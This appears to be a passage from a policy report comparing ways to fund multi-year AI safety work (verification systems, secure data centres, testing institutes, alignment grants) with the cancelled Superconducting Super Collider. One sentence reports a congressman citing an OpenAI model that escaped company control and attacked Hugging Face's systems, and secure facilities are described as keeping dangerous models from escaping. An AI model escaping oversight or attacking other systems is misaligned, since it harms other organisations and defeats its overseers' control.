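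On balance, verification research is divisible, and inspections could begin almost immediately where governments allowed them. But a system meant to stop a determined state from cheating is close to indivisible, because most of its value comes from covering the last few percent of chips.

### Secure data centres

Researchers who test a dangerous model need somewhere to run it where nobody can steal it and it cannot escape. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), by the non-profit research organisation RAND, describes facilities designed to protect trained models against the most capable foreign intelligence services. RAND says operators could build them now with proven technology. Their limited outside connections, fixed software and tight entry controls would make them unsuitable for ordinary business.

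The Institute for Progress quotes RAND's estimates that a proof-of-concept facility would cost $37 million to $50 million and a large one $277 million to $345 million. The proof-of-concept facility would cost about a seventh as much and would still be useful for testing a few sensitive models. No comparable part of the collider could have done physics for a seventh of the full price.

Each building is less divisible than the programme as a whole. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for protection against the most capable states, starts with the requirements that operators must plan years ahead, including construction and hardware purchases. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* says that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and is sometimes the only option. If a legislature paid for the building this year and left the security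 for next year, it might have to pay for some of the construction twice.

Secure data centres are mainly lumpy. They need a lot of money during construction, but a government can start with a small one and stop there. They should have a better salvage value than the collider's tunnel, because AI chips and buildings with large power supplies have other buyers. But the chips lose value quickly as newer ones appear, so a project that stalled for three years would get much less for them.

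### Testing institutes and research programmes

Government testing institutes spend most of their money on staff and computing. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both test advanced models, and officials learn something from each completed test even if the institute closes the following year. The Institute for Progress recommends at least $84 million a year for CAISI, based on an earlier proposal for 184 staff, or about $460,000 per person including computing and other costs.

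These institutes are therefore divisible but have little salvage value. Their tests go out of date as new models appear, and experts who lose their jobs can easily find work at AI companies. A government that reopened an institute two years after closing it would have to recruit most of the staff again.

An institute becomes less divisible when the law gives it a job it has to finish. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) concluded that a proposed requirement for companies to pass an assessment before releasing their most advanced models would be effective only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. Suppose five companies each want to release a model and the government can afford to test three. Those three tests are worth roughly three-fifths as much as five if the institute only gives advice, but if the law requires an assessment before release, the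 government has to delay the other two models or let them through untested.

Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, is even easier to divide. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* reports that AISI's fund offers £5 million in grants of up to £200,000. That pays for at least 25 projects, and cancelling the last ten would not ruin the others.

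Longer programmes are harder to classify. Scher and Thiergart think that training AI systems to refuse to help break an international agreement would probably take a few years of research for current systems, but could be extremely difficult for much more capable ones. If alignment methods work on every model except the most powerful, the worst risk remains, and in that sense the research could be as indivisible as the collider. But unlike a partial ring of magnets, a partial solution makes existing systems safer and gives researchers something to build on. The main uncertainty is whether the research will succeed, and changing the funding rules would not resolve it.

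*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes giving verification research to a national laboratory of the Department of Energy, which owned the collider. If Congress cut the project, an existing laboratory would have other work for the staff, as Fermilab would have had for the collider's builders had it been built there.

The table compares these investments with the collider. The entries without figures are rough judgements.

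| Investment | Smallest useful size | Time before first use | Fixed running cost | Salvage value | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Collider | Nearly all of $11 billion | At least 10 years | Very high | Very low | Indivisible and lumpy |
| Inspections and whistleblower programmes | One site or one programme | Months, if governments agree | Moderate | Experience and records | Gradual |
| Prototype verification device | About $30 million | 2 to 3 years | One specialist team | Designs and expertise | Lumpy but small |
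| Verification system that can stop a determined state | Nearly all large groups of chips in the countries involved | Several years | High | Moderate, through domestic and commercial uses | Close to indivisible |
| Secure data centre | $37 million to $50 million | Construction time | High | Moderate but falling | Lumpy |
| Testing institute | A team that can test one model | Months | Nearly the whole budget | Low | Gradual, unless the law requires every model to be tested |
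| Alignment research | A grant of up to £200,000 | 1 to 3 years for a typical project | Low | Papers and trained people | Mostly gradual |

### How governments pay for the work now

AISI has the most detailed public plan. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and has no legal existence separate from the ministry. DSIT (2025) allocated it £66 million for the financial year 2025–26 and plans £60 million for each of the following four years, which adds up to £240 million for the four years to March 2030. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, the £240 million comes from the £2 billion the government set aside for its AI plan in 2025.

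The £60 million doesn't rise with prices. If inflation averages 2 percent, the last year's money will buy about 6 percent less than the first year's. DSIT describes the allocation as enough to maintain the institute's current operations. But in October 2026, ahead of its annual budget, the government announced an additional £120 million (Hürriyet Daily News, *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). If the institute receives all of it by March 2030, its four-year total will rise by half. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) describes the wider package of AI measures.

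DSIT calls its figures "a guide" and reserves the right to move money between years, reuse what a programme does not spend, and cut investments that are not delivering the expected results. Parliament also votes on the department's spending every year, and the amounts can differ from the long-term plan. In its revised request for 2025–26, DSIT asked for nearly three times as much day-to-day money as the 2025 Spending Review had planned, but about 1 percent less for capital, the category that includes most research. The institute's managers can plan for four years, but ministers can change the plan without passing a law.

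The same plan gives £1,220 million over four years to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research. ARIA's initial five-year budget was £800 million, according to Times Higher Education's *Reeves uplifts Aria budget to £1 billion and funds AI courses* (2025). ARIA has a programme called Safeguarded AI, but spends most of its money on other fields.

ARIA is better protected than AISI because, under the law that created it, ministers cannot dissolve it before 2032. The law does not protect the size of its budget. ARIA is due to receive £220 million in 2026–27 and £400 million in 2029–30, and that last year accounts for a third of the four-year total. Britain must hold its next general election by August 2029, and a new government might well review money that its predecessor had promised but not spent. ARIA can also close its own programmes, so a researcher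 there depends on the agency's managers as well as on ministers.

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department agency that sets measurement standards. NIST gets its regular funding from a yearly appropriations act (House Science Committee, 2026). For fiscal 2026, Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion, including $55 million for AI research, of which $10 million was for CAISI (*House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*, 2026).

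Congress told NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI but only "up to" $10 million on CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*. NIST could therefore give CAISI less than $10 million without breaking Congress's instructions.

FedScoop reports that CAISI had received the same amount in each of the two previous years. At the October 2026 exchange rate, AISI's £60 million is about $80 million, which is eight times CAISI's amount and close to the $84 million that the Institute for Progress recommends for CAISI.

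The amount for 2027 was in dispute for much of 2026. The President's budget proposed cuts to NIST, according to Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump's FY27 budget* (2026), while the members who signed the House letter asked for full funding. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, offered an amendment to raise CAISI's funding to $100 million. He argued that the case had become more urgent after one of OpenAI's models escaped the company's control and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

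The European AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, is part of the European Commission. Its staff are Commission employees, and it is funded by the Commission's administrative budget and EU digital programmes rather than a grant of its own. The EU sets spending ceilings for seven years at a time, and the current period ends in 2027. Within those ceilings, the European Parliament and the member states adopt a budget every year. The Commission can also move staff between its departments.

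| Body | Planned money | Period | Who can reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £240 million, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | April 2026 to March 2030 for the £240 million | DSIT ministers, or Parliament in its yearly votes |
| ARIA | £1,220 million | April 2026 to March 2030 | DSIT ministers, or Parliament in its yearly votes |
| CAISI | Up to $10 million | Fiscal 2026 | NIST within the limit, or Congress each year |
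| European AI Office | A share of the Commission's budget | Yearly, under ceilings that run to 2027 | The Commission, or the European Parliament and member states in the yearly budget |

The British bodies can plan further ahead than CAISI, but none of the four has the fully funded account that American budget rules recommend for a construction project. This is much less serious for bodies whose work produces results gradually than it would be if one of them had to build a secure data centre or a large verification system out of the same money.

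### OpenAI's fifth

Companies can also make multi-year promises. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Co-founder Ilya Sutskever and alignment researcher Jan Leike were to lead it. OpenAI said that over the next four years it would dedicate 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured to the problem.

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had been struggling to get enough computing power. Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to the promised share and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. Baker and colleagues cite Kahn's article as evidence that leading AI companies have sometimes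 fallen short of their commitments to invest in safety.

Even as written, the promise was weaker than it sounded. It covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, not a fifth of what it acquired later. If a company's computing power triples every year, a fifth of the original amount is about 7 percent of the total after one year and 2 percent after two. The announcement also gave no schedule, so outsiders could not tell in any given month whether OpenAI was behind. And the people who had made the promise could withdraw it without asking anyone, whereas Congress had to vote in public to stop the collider.

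The loss was smaller than the collider's in that most of the knowledge survived, because alignment research is divisible and its researchers can move. The team had already published research, and Leike soon went to Anthropic, a rival company, to lead similar work. But the team lost the chance to run the large experiments it had planned around the promised computing power.

### The Edinburgh supercomputer

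Britain made a similar promise and withdrew it within a year. In October 2023 the Conservative government chose the University of Edinburgh to host an "exascale" supercomputer, which can do a billion billion calculations a second. It was to cost about £800 million and serve scientists in many fields, including AI. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 cancelled it a month later, along with £500 million for the AI Research Resource, a set of computers for AI researchers. Labour ministers said the Conservatives had announced both projects without setting aside the money.

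By then the university had spent £31 million on a building to house the machine, about 4 percent of the planned cost. In June 2025 the Labour government reversed its decision and promised up to £750 million for a supercomputer at Edinburgh. Its spending plans that month also included a twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource, according to Civil Service World.

A single supercomputer is indivisible, but it is much easier to restart than a collider. Its main parts are commercial products, and a later purchase may get better chips for the same price. The building kept most of its value because it could hold whichever machine the government eventually bought. Researchers still waited about ten months to learn whether they would get a machine, and some may have made other plans.

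The Edinburgh project also shows the difference between a long-term promise and long-term funding. A new government found that no budget contained the money, so it could cancel the promise without withdrawing any allocated funds. The project did not end because its supporters lost a yearly vote on an instalment.

### The bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three major bills on advanced AI that members of Congress had proposed by early December 2026. None had become law by then. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

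The bills would need very different amounts of public money. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. It would also let CAISI require limits on how fast a developer's models improve. The government would have to hire enough experts to do all this. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. That bill and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act both rely on independent organisations for testing. Companies could pay those organisations directly, although the regulator would still need staff to judge their work. A White House group called the SI Force has already told leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

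The Institute for Security and Technology thinks government testers could be faster and more independent than a new private industry, because there are only about five leading companies to assess. If so, government testing might work better, though it would cost taxpayers more and be more exposed to cuts in the yearly budget.

Hashim and colleagues compare the bills' powers but give no dollar figures. An earlier discussion draft from Trahan and Obernolte, released in June 2026, would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI from fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance website. CAISI would have received no extra money until Congress also passed an appropriation. The authorization would have given CAISI's managers a target to cite each year, but appropriators could have ignored it.

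The appropriations committees would also have to fund a regulator under any of the three bills through the yearly act that pays for NIST and the rest of the Commerce Department, unless Congress wrote the money into the law itself or let the regulator charge fees. The timing makes this harder for the SAFE AI Act, because most of its measures would take effect after 18 months, and at least one new fiscal year would begin before then. The regulator would have to recruit its evaluators with money that Congress had not yet approved when it voted for the law. If that money came late or fell short, the duty to test would begin on schedule without enough people to carry it out.

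The bills will also lapse if the current Congress does not pass them before it ends in early January 2027. Their sponsors would then have to start again in the next Congress.

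## Ways to fund multi-year AI safety work, tested against the case

A government or donor that wanted a working verification system would have to pay for it over several years, and could do so in different ways. The Super Collider's history provides a test of each, though people who write about AI have rarely used it.

### What writers on AI have taken from big science

*Building Big Science from the Bottom Up*, an essay on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, is one of the few texts on AI safety to mention the collider. It credits the project's end to prominent physicists from other specialities, who told Congress that the collider would deprive their fields of funding. This explanation is too simple, because the House was also reacting to the deficit and to the collider's price and management. The essay recommends that AI safety start with small collaborations between scientists,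 engineers and policymakers, which could combine into something larger once they work well. This is sensible advice for a field with few established teams, but the essay doesn't say who should pay for the larger project or for how long.

Proposals for big AI projects more often cite projects that survived. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the phrase "CERN for AI" was inspired by CERN, the International Space Station and ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests an international AI Safety Project like ITER and CERN, with its own computing power and access to companies' models. Chessen and Martell (2025) prefer the Apollo programme to the Manhattan Project as a model for an American project to build human-level AI. Governments have kept paying for all of these, although ITER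 is still unfinished. Planning from this list alone would be too optimistic, because two-thirds of the 46 large Department of Energy projects that ended between 1980 and 1996 stopped before completion.

Curl (2024), in *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization*, complains that proposals for international AI bodies often neglect funding, even though some call for budgets above $100 billion. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, does discuss funding. It wants a European AI laboratory that would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. CFG's *Building CERN for AI* says that most of the initial money must come as "secure, upfront commitments", so that managers can invest, award grants and hire with confidence. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* cites a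 confederation of European AI laboratories that credits CERN's treaty with making CERN's funding substantial, stable and long-term.

The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends a dedicated public programme for verification research. It could resemble the programmes of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, or be a focused research organisation, which exists to finish one technical project. In a separate essay on research funding, IFP notes that the standard American medical research grant gives one investigator about $600,000 over three to five years. It considers such grants a poor fit for ambitious AI projects, which need a team, specialised computing and stable funding.

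These arguments support stable funding, but they draw on CERN and other successful projects. The lessons of the collider's failure for each way of funding AI safety are mostly inferences.

### Five ways to pay

| Design | Collider failure it would prevent | What it would leave or worsen |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly grants | None, though they limit the loss if the project is a mistake | Repeated votes, stretch-outs and low first estimates |
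| Fully funded stages | Starting construction before settling the design | A risk of cancellation or delay between stages |
| One full commitment | Repeated votes, and partners who wait to see if the project survives | A larger loss if the design fails |
| Endowment or multi-year gift | Cancellation in an unrelated budget fight | Too little money for a large system, and less outside scrutiny |
| Treaty body with assessed contributions | Reliance on foreign money that nobody has promised | A slow start, and yearly votes in national legislatures |

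### Yearly grants

Short grants are common in AI safety. The AI Safety Fund, which AI companies and philanthropists set up, limited projects to one year and $500,000 in *AI Agent Verification and Evaluation* (2024). A joint call by Google DeepMind, ARIA and others offered up to $1 million over one or two years, according to Granted AI's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* (2026).

This works well for a team that wants to test a set of AI agents and publish the results. If the funder doesn't renew the grant, the published results are still useful. A team building a tamper-proof monitoring device has more to lose, because an unfinished device can't monitor anything.

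The collider's stretch-out problem can also appear in a small project. Suppose a team costs $10 million a year and has $30 million of equipment to buy and test. On a budget of $20 million a year, it would finish in three years and spend $60 million. On $15 million a year, it would need six years and spend $90 million.

Yearly grants also give applicants the same temptation the Department of Energy had to start with a low estimate.

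### Fully funded stages

Early verification work is cheap. Milton (2026), in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, estimates that the world has spent less than £15 million on technical verification research for international agreements, and that only about 15 engineers work on it full time. Milton thinks £10 million would be enough to put Britain in the lead. Milton runs Amodo, which would benefit from more spending.

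Milton's plan has natural stages, and the AI Security Institute would learn something from each even if the next never happened. It would begin by reviewing existing pilots, perhaps trying to disguise model training as ordinary use. This stage would require no grants to outside groups. The institute would then fund new teams, build one of its own and host joint experiments with companies and other governments. Nuclear arms control offers a precedent. In 1988 and 1990 Britain held mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites to test whether it could prove compliance without giving away secrets.

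Useful stages are harder to find once installation begins. A government might equip half of its data centres as one stage, but a cheat could use the other half. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* also mentions commercial uses, which could supply a better first stage. Equipment that let one company prove to customers which model it is running would be useful even if governments never signed a treaty.

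A project's design also affects whether it can be funded in stages. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system that engineers could add to existing chips and, in principle, build from off-the-shelf parts. If that is right, a funder could equip one data centre, learn from it and equip the next, without first paying for a new kind of chip. The collider's builders could not test a small working version of their ring first.

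Funding a project in stages still leaves a gap after each stage, while the team waits for the next decision and its engineers look for other jobs. A funder can set aside money in advance to pay the team through this gap. Six months' pay for 20 engineers who cost $400,000 a year each comes to $4 million, which adds 5% to the cost of an $80 million prototype.

OMB requires agencies to justify a prototype as carefully as any other capital asset. This rule can help keep a funder from approving each stage only because the previous one went well. By June 1993 the collider's magnets worked, but Congress could not tell from that whether the whole machine was worth another $9 billion.

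### One full commitment

A single funding commitment at the start would remove the repeated votes and give partners a reason to join early, but it would not correct a bad cost estimate like the collider's first one.

Even CFG's proposal would not fully fund a permanent laboratory. CFG says AI chips last about four years on average and the initial €35 billion cannot sustain operations indefinitely. A laboratory that bought most of its chips in the first year would need to replace them soon after the three-year commitment ended. It would then have to ask governments for a large sum, with staff, buildings and ageing equipment already in place. Three years of research might well be worth the money even if the laboratory then closed, but the founders would need to show this before they started.

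The size of the request is also a problem. Legislators who would approve a $20 million design study may refuse $500 million for an untested system. In 1998 Congress refused to commit the money in advance even for projects it then funded year by year.

### Endowments and multi-year gifts

A private donor can promise money for several years without a legislature's approval. In its *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, Longview Philanthropy expected to award between $2 million and $10 million for research on verification hardware, including designs and prototypes. If a donor pays such a grant in full at the start, a budget fight in Congress cannot interrupt it. A pledge paid year by year is less secure, as OpenAI's safety team found with its promised computing power.

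An endowment, which spends only its investment income, suits a programme with steady costs better than one with large costs concentrated in a few years. At a payout of 4 percent, a team that costs $10 million a year needs an endowment of $250 million. Installing a large verification system might cost roughly $133 million a year for three years, which would require an endowment of $3.3 billion. A donor with that much money could pay for the whole installation directly and have nearly $3 billion left.

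Donors also cannot make governments accept inspectors or put equipment in Chinese data centres. They may be most useful in paying for early prototypes and keeping a good team together while governments decide on the next stage.

Private money usually brings less public scrutiny. Auditors made the collider managers' work harder, but they also exposed unreliable accounts and omitted costs. A donor would have to hire independent reviewers to get the same information, and be willing to read reports that might embarrass everyone involved.

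### A treaty body with assessed contributions

A treaty can require each member to pay a fixed share of the budget, called an assessed contribution. The collider's planners relied instead on voluntary foreign contributions, most of which never came. Curl recommends that an international AI body be able to perform its core functions without any voluntary contributions. The World Health Organization gets over 75 percent of its budget from voluntary contributions, and critics say this makes it too anxious to please its donors. The problem would be worse for a verification body, which might have to accuse a major donor of cheating.

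Curl reviewed the budgets of 20 international organisations and estimated that a body to enforce AI standards might cost $50 million to $500 million a year. A joint research programme might cost $1 billion to $10 billion. Audit fees could pay for some enforcement. If about 45 companies each paid $200,000 a year, the body would collect roughly $9 million, less than a fifth of the lowest estimate for enforcement.

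Curl also wants each member's contribution to reflect what it gains from the organisation. For example, the International Maritime Organization charges members according to the size of their merchant fleets. The obvious equivalent for AI would be a charge for each chip, but countries would then save money by under-declaring the chips that inspectors need to count. Basing contributions on national income, as CERN does, would avoid giving members another reason to hide chips.

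A treaty can also make a project harder to abandon, as Giudice thinks foreign agreements did for the space station. But Congress would still have to appropriate the American share of a treaty body's budget. If the United States or China stopped paying, the body would lose a large contributor. If that country also stopped admitting inspectors, there would be little point in keeping the body going.

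The terms for leaving also matter. According to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*, the founding members signed on 16 July 2026. A member can withdraw with a year's notice but must settle its annual contributions (Magliveras, 2026). By contrast, CFG notes that countries commit to financing CERN for at least seven years. A one-year notice period gives little protection to a system that takes three years to install, because a member could give notice in the first year and leave before the end of the second.

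Some flexibility is still useful. During Greece's debt crisis in 2011, CERN suspended the country's fees and let it remain a member. CERN could do this because Greece paid only a small part of the budget. A verification body that depended on two large contributors would need a reserve to survive a missed payment from either.

### A worked example

Suppose a government wants a system for checking compliance with an AI agreement. Engineers spend $20 million on the design in the first year and $80 million on a prototype in the second. If the prototype works, they spend $400 million over the next three years installing the system. These figures are invented, but a five-year schedule is plausible. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

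Suppose also that whoever controls the money has an 85 percent chance of saying yes at each decision, and that the programme ends at the first no. If the design is certain to work, the chance of finishing depends only on the number of decisions:

- Five yearly decisions give 0.85^5, or 0.44.
- Three decisions, one for each stage, give 0.85^3, or 0.61.
- One decision gives 0.85.

A single commitment looks best on these numbers, but it can waste money if the prototype shows that the design doesn't work. Suppose there is an even chance of that. If the design fails, a government that decides in stages will keep the last $400 million, which a government that has already committed everything cannot recover. Staging would therefore save an expected $200 million.

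If the government can recover unspent money, this disadvantage disappears. It could commit the full $500 million at the start but release the last $400 million only if the prototype passes a test. The programme would then depend on one political decision and that test.

The next table compares the four arrangements when the prototype has an even chance of failing. The net value is the chance of getting a working system times the value of that system, minus the expected spending. An unfinished system counts as worthless. With three stages, for example, the chance of a working system is 0.61 × 0.5, or about 0.31, and the expected spending is $198 million. If a working system is worth $1 billion, the net value is $307 million − $198 million, or $109 million.

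| Arrangement | Chance of a working system | Net value if the system is worth $1 billion ($ million) | Net value if it is worth $3 billion ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five yearly decisions | 0.22 | 42 | 485 |
| Three stage decisions | 0.31 | 109 | 724 |
| One commitment, money not recoverable | 0.43 | 0 | 850 |
| One commitment with a test | 0.43 | 170 | 1,020 |

A single commitment without a test is worse than funding in stages if a working system is worth less than about $1.9 billion. Above that, the better chance of finishing outweighs the wasted money. People who think a verified agreement could prevent a catastrophe would put the value far higher, so they might reasonably accept the waste. A single commitment with a test does better than stages in both columns because it reduces the number of political decisions while still using the technical evidence.

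This result assumes that a government is as likely to approve $500 million at once as $20 million. The commitment with a test beats funding in stages only if its chance of approval is above 55 percent for a system worth $1 billion, or 60 percent for one worth $3 billion. With a cautious legislature, the chance could easily be lower than either figure. As with the collider's votes, treating the decisions as independent probably exaggerates the gaps.

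The test would need an outside judge, chosen before funding begins, because a team whose next $400 million depends on a prototype will be tempted to find that it passed. In the collider's case, the Department of Energy had an independent cost estimate but gave Congress a much lower one.

### Where AI differs from the collider

The biggest difference is the speed of AI development. The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI could replace the best human AI researchers. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected this to happen in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Less than three months earlier, even the group member with the earliest forecast had put the chance of it happening before 2029 at only 50 percent.

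If the forecasters are right, a five-year programme that starts in January 2027 will still be working on its design or prototype when such AI arrives, and will not finish installing the system until the end of 2031. This is a reason to move quickly, but also to avoid a long fixed plan, since the agreement governments want in 2029 may be very different from the one engineers designed for in 2027. The forecast could be wrong, and it has already changed a lot. The forecasters revised it mainly because they estimated that AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled its historical pace. The acceleration they inferred from that estimate was of a kind that had been very unlikely under their own models. A plan that depends on the state of AI several years ahead is therefore fragile whichever way the forecasts move next.

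*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives another reason for speed. It models a pause in AI development during which computing power keeps growing, so a country that cheats can catch up with the frozen frontier sooner and leave its rival less time to respond. In the model, safety research that both sides match and verify keeps the agreement workable until month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but both are well short of five years. Governments that wait for a pause to begin before building verification equipment might not have it until after the agreement has broken down.

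In the worked example, the government could save a year by running the design and prototype stages together. That would risk the first $100 million all at once, but it would also remove one decision and raise the chance of finishing, if the design works, from 0.61 to 0.72. Such haste was a mistake for the collider, because physicists could have waited a year for a better design, but waiting may do much more harm in the case of AI.

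AI may also speed up some of the work. The second version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* says that AI agents can write more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, but that people's ability to check it has not kept pace. A verification team might therefore finish its code much sooner than planned and spend most of its time looking for flaws. AI would do less to speed up negotiations over who may enter a data centre.

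One way to handle this uncertainty is to fix the funding and let the work change. According to Granted AI, DARPA and the National Science Foundation are planning a research programme that would run for several years and revisit its 15 priority problems every six months. These reviews would determine what the researchers do next, whereas Congress voted each year on whether to keep funding the collider at all. But a team that has to redesign its device twice a year may never finish one.

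Much safety research also produces knowledge at every stage, so stopping early wastes less than canceling the collider did. Even a failed prototype can show other teams which approach to avoid, if its builders publish the result. The worked example counts an unfinished system as worthless, so it makes yearly and staged funding look somewhat worse than they would be for ordinary research.

AI safety has less local support than the collider, which nearly every House member from Texas defended to the end. A field with 15 full-time engineers has no comparable group of legislators behind it. Milton tries to give verification a regional appeal by pointing to Amodo's research cluster in the north of England and suggesting experiments in the areas that Britain has set aside for AI data centres. This could help, but the collider's local benefits also lost it support in the states that had competed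 for the site and failed. Verification also has support within AI companies. Milton reports that more than 1,000 of their employees asked the American government in July 2026 to back an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI. These employees may be influential, but few legislators would lose an election over the issue.

### Questions to answer before starting

1. What could people use if the money stopped after each stage? The collider had no useful stopping point. A verification programme should name the users of each stage, and ideally one of them should be willing to pay.

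2. How much of the system has to be in place before it works? Physicists needed the whole ring. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that about 99 percent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare. If so, the funder needs a plan for nearly all of those sites, and some other way to find the rest.

3. What has the budget left out? The Department of Energy expected other budgets to pay $1.25 billion of the collider's costs. For verification, the equivalent might be inspectors, replacement chips and the cost to companies of shutting down a data centre while engineers install the equipment.

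4. What evidence would make the funder stop, and who will judge it? The House voted to start building in June 1989, before the redesign showed how much the collider would cost. It is easier to agree on a test before anyone's job depends on the result.

5. Can the managers say what the work has cost so far? The collider's managers still had no reliable forecast of its final cost more than four years into their contract. A small team doesn't need a system built for military projects, but it should be able to compare the money spent with the work done from the first month.

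6. Which partners have signed, and what can the project do without them? Unlike CERN, the Super Collider's managers had no smaller machine to fall back on when foreign money did not arrive. If China refuses to take part, a verification programme might still produce equipment that companies or other countries would use.

7. What is the lowest yearly budget at which the work will still finish? The SSC Laboratory found that with $550 million a year it never would. A funder who expects cuts should work out this figure in advance and be ready to shrink or end the project if the budget falls below it.

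8. Who will lose money to the project, and who will defend it? Physicists in other fields opposed the collider because they feared for their own grants. Researchers who work on alignment or testing might feel the same about a $400 million verification system, especially if it came out of a fixed safety budget.

9. Could somebody else restart the work? Physics World reports that the collider's opponents in Congress insisted on making it impossible to revive, and that the shafts were filled with rock from the digging before groundwater flooded the tunnel. A funder can do the opposite by requiring the team to publish its designs and test results as it goes, except where they would help someone defeat the equipment.
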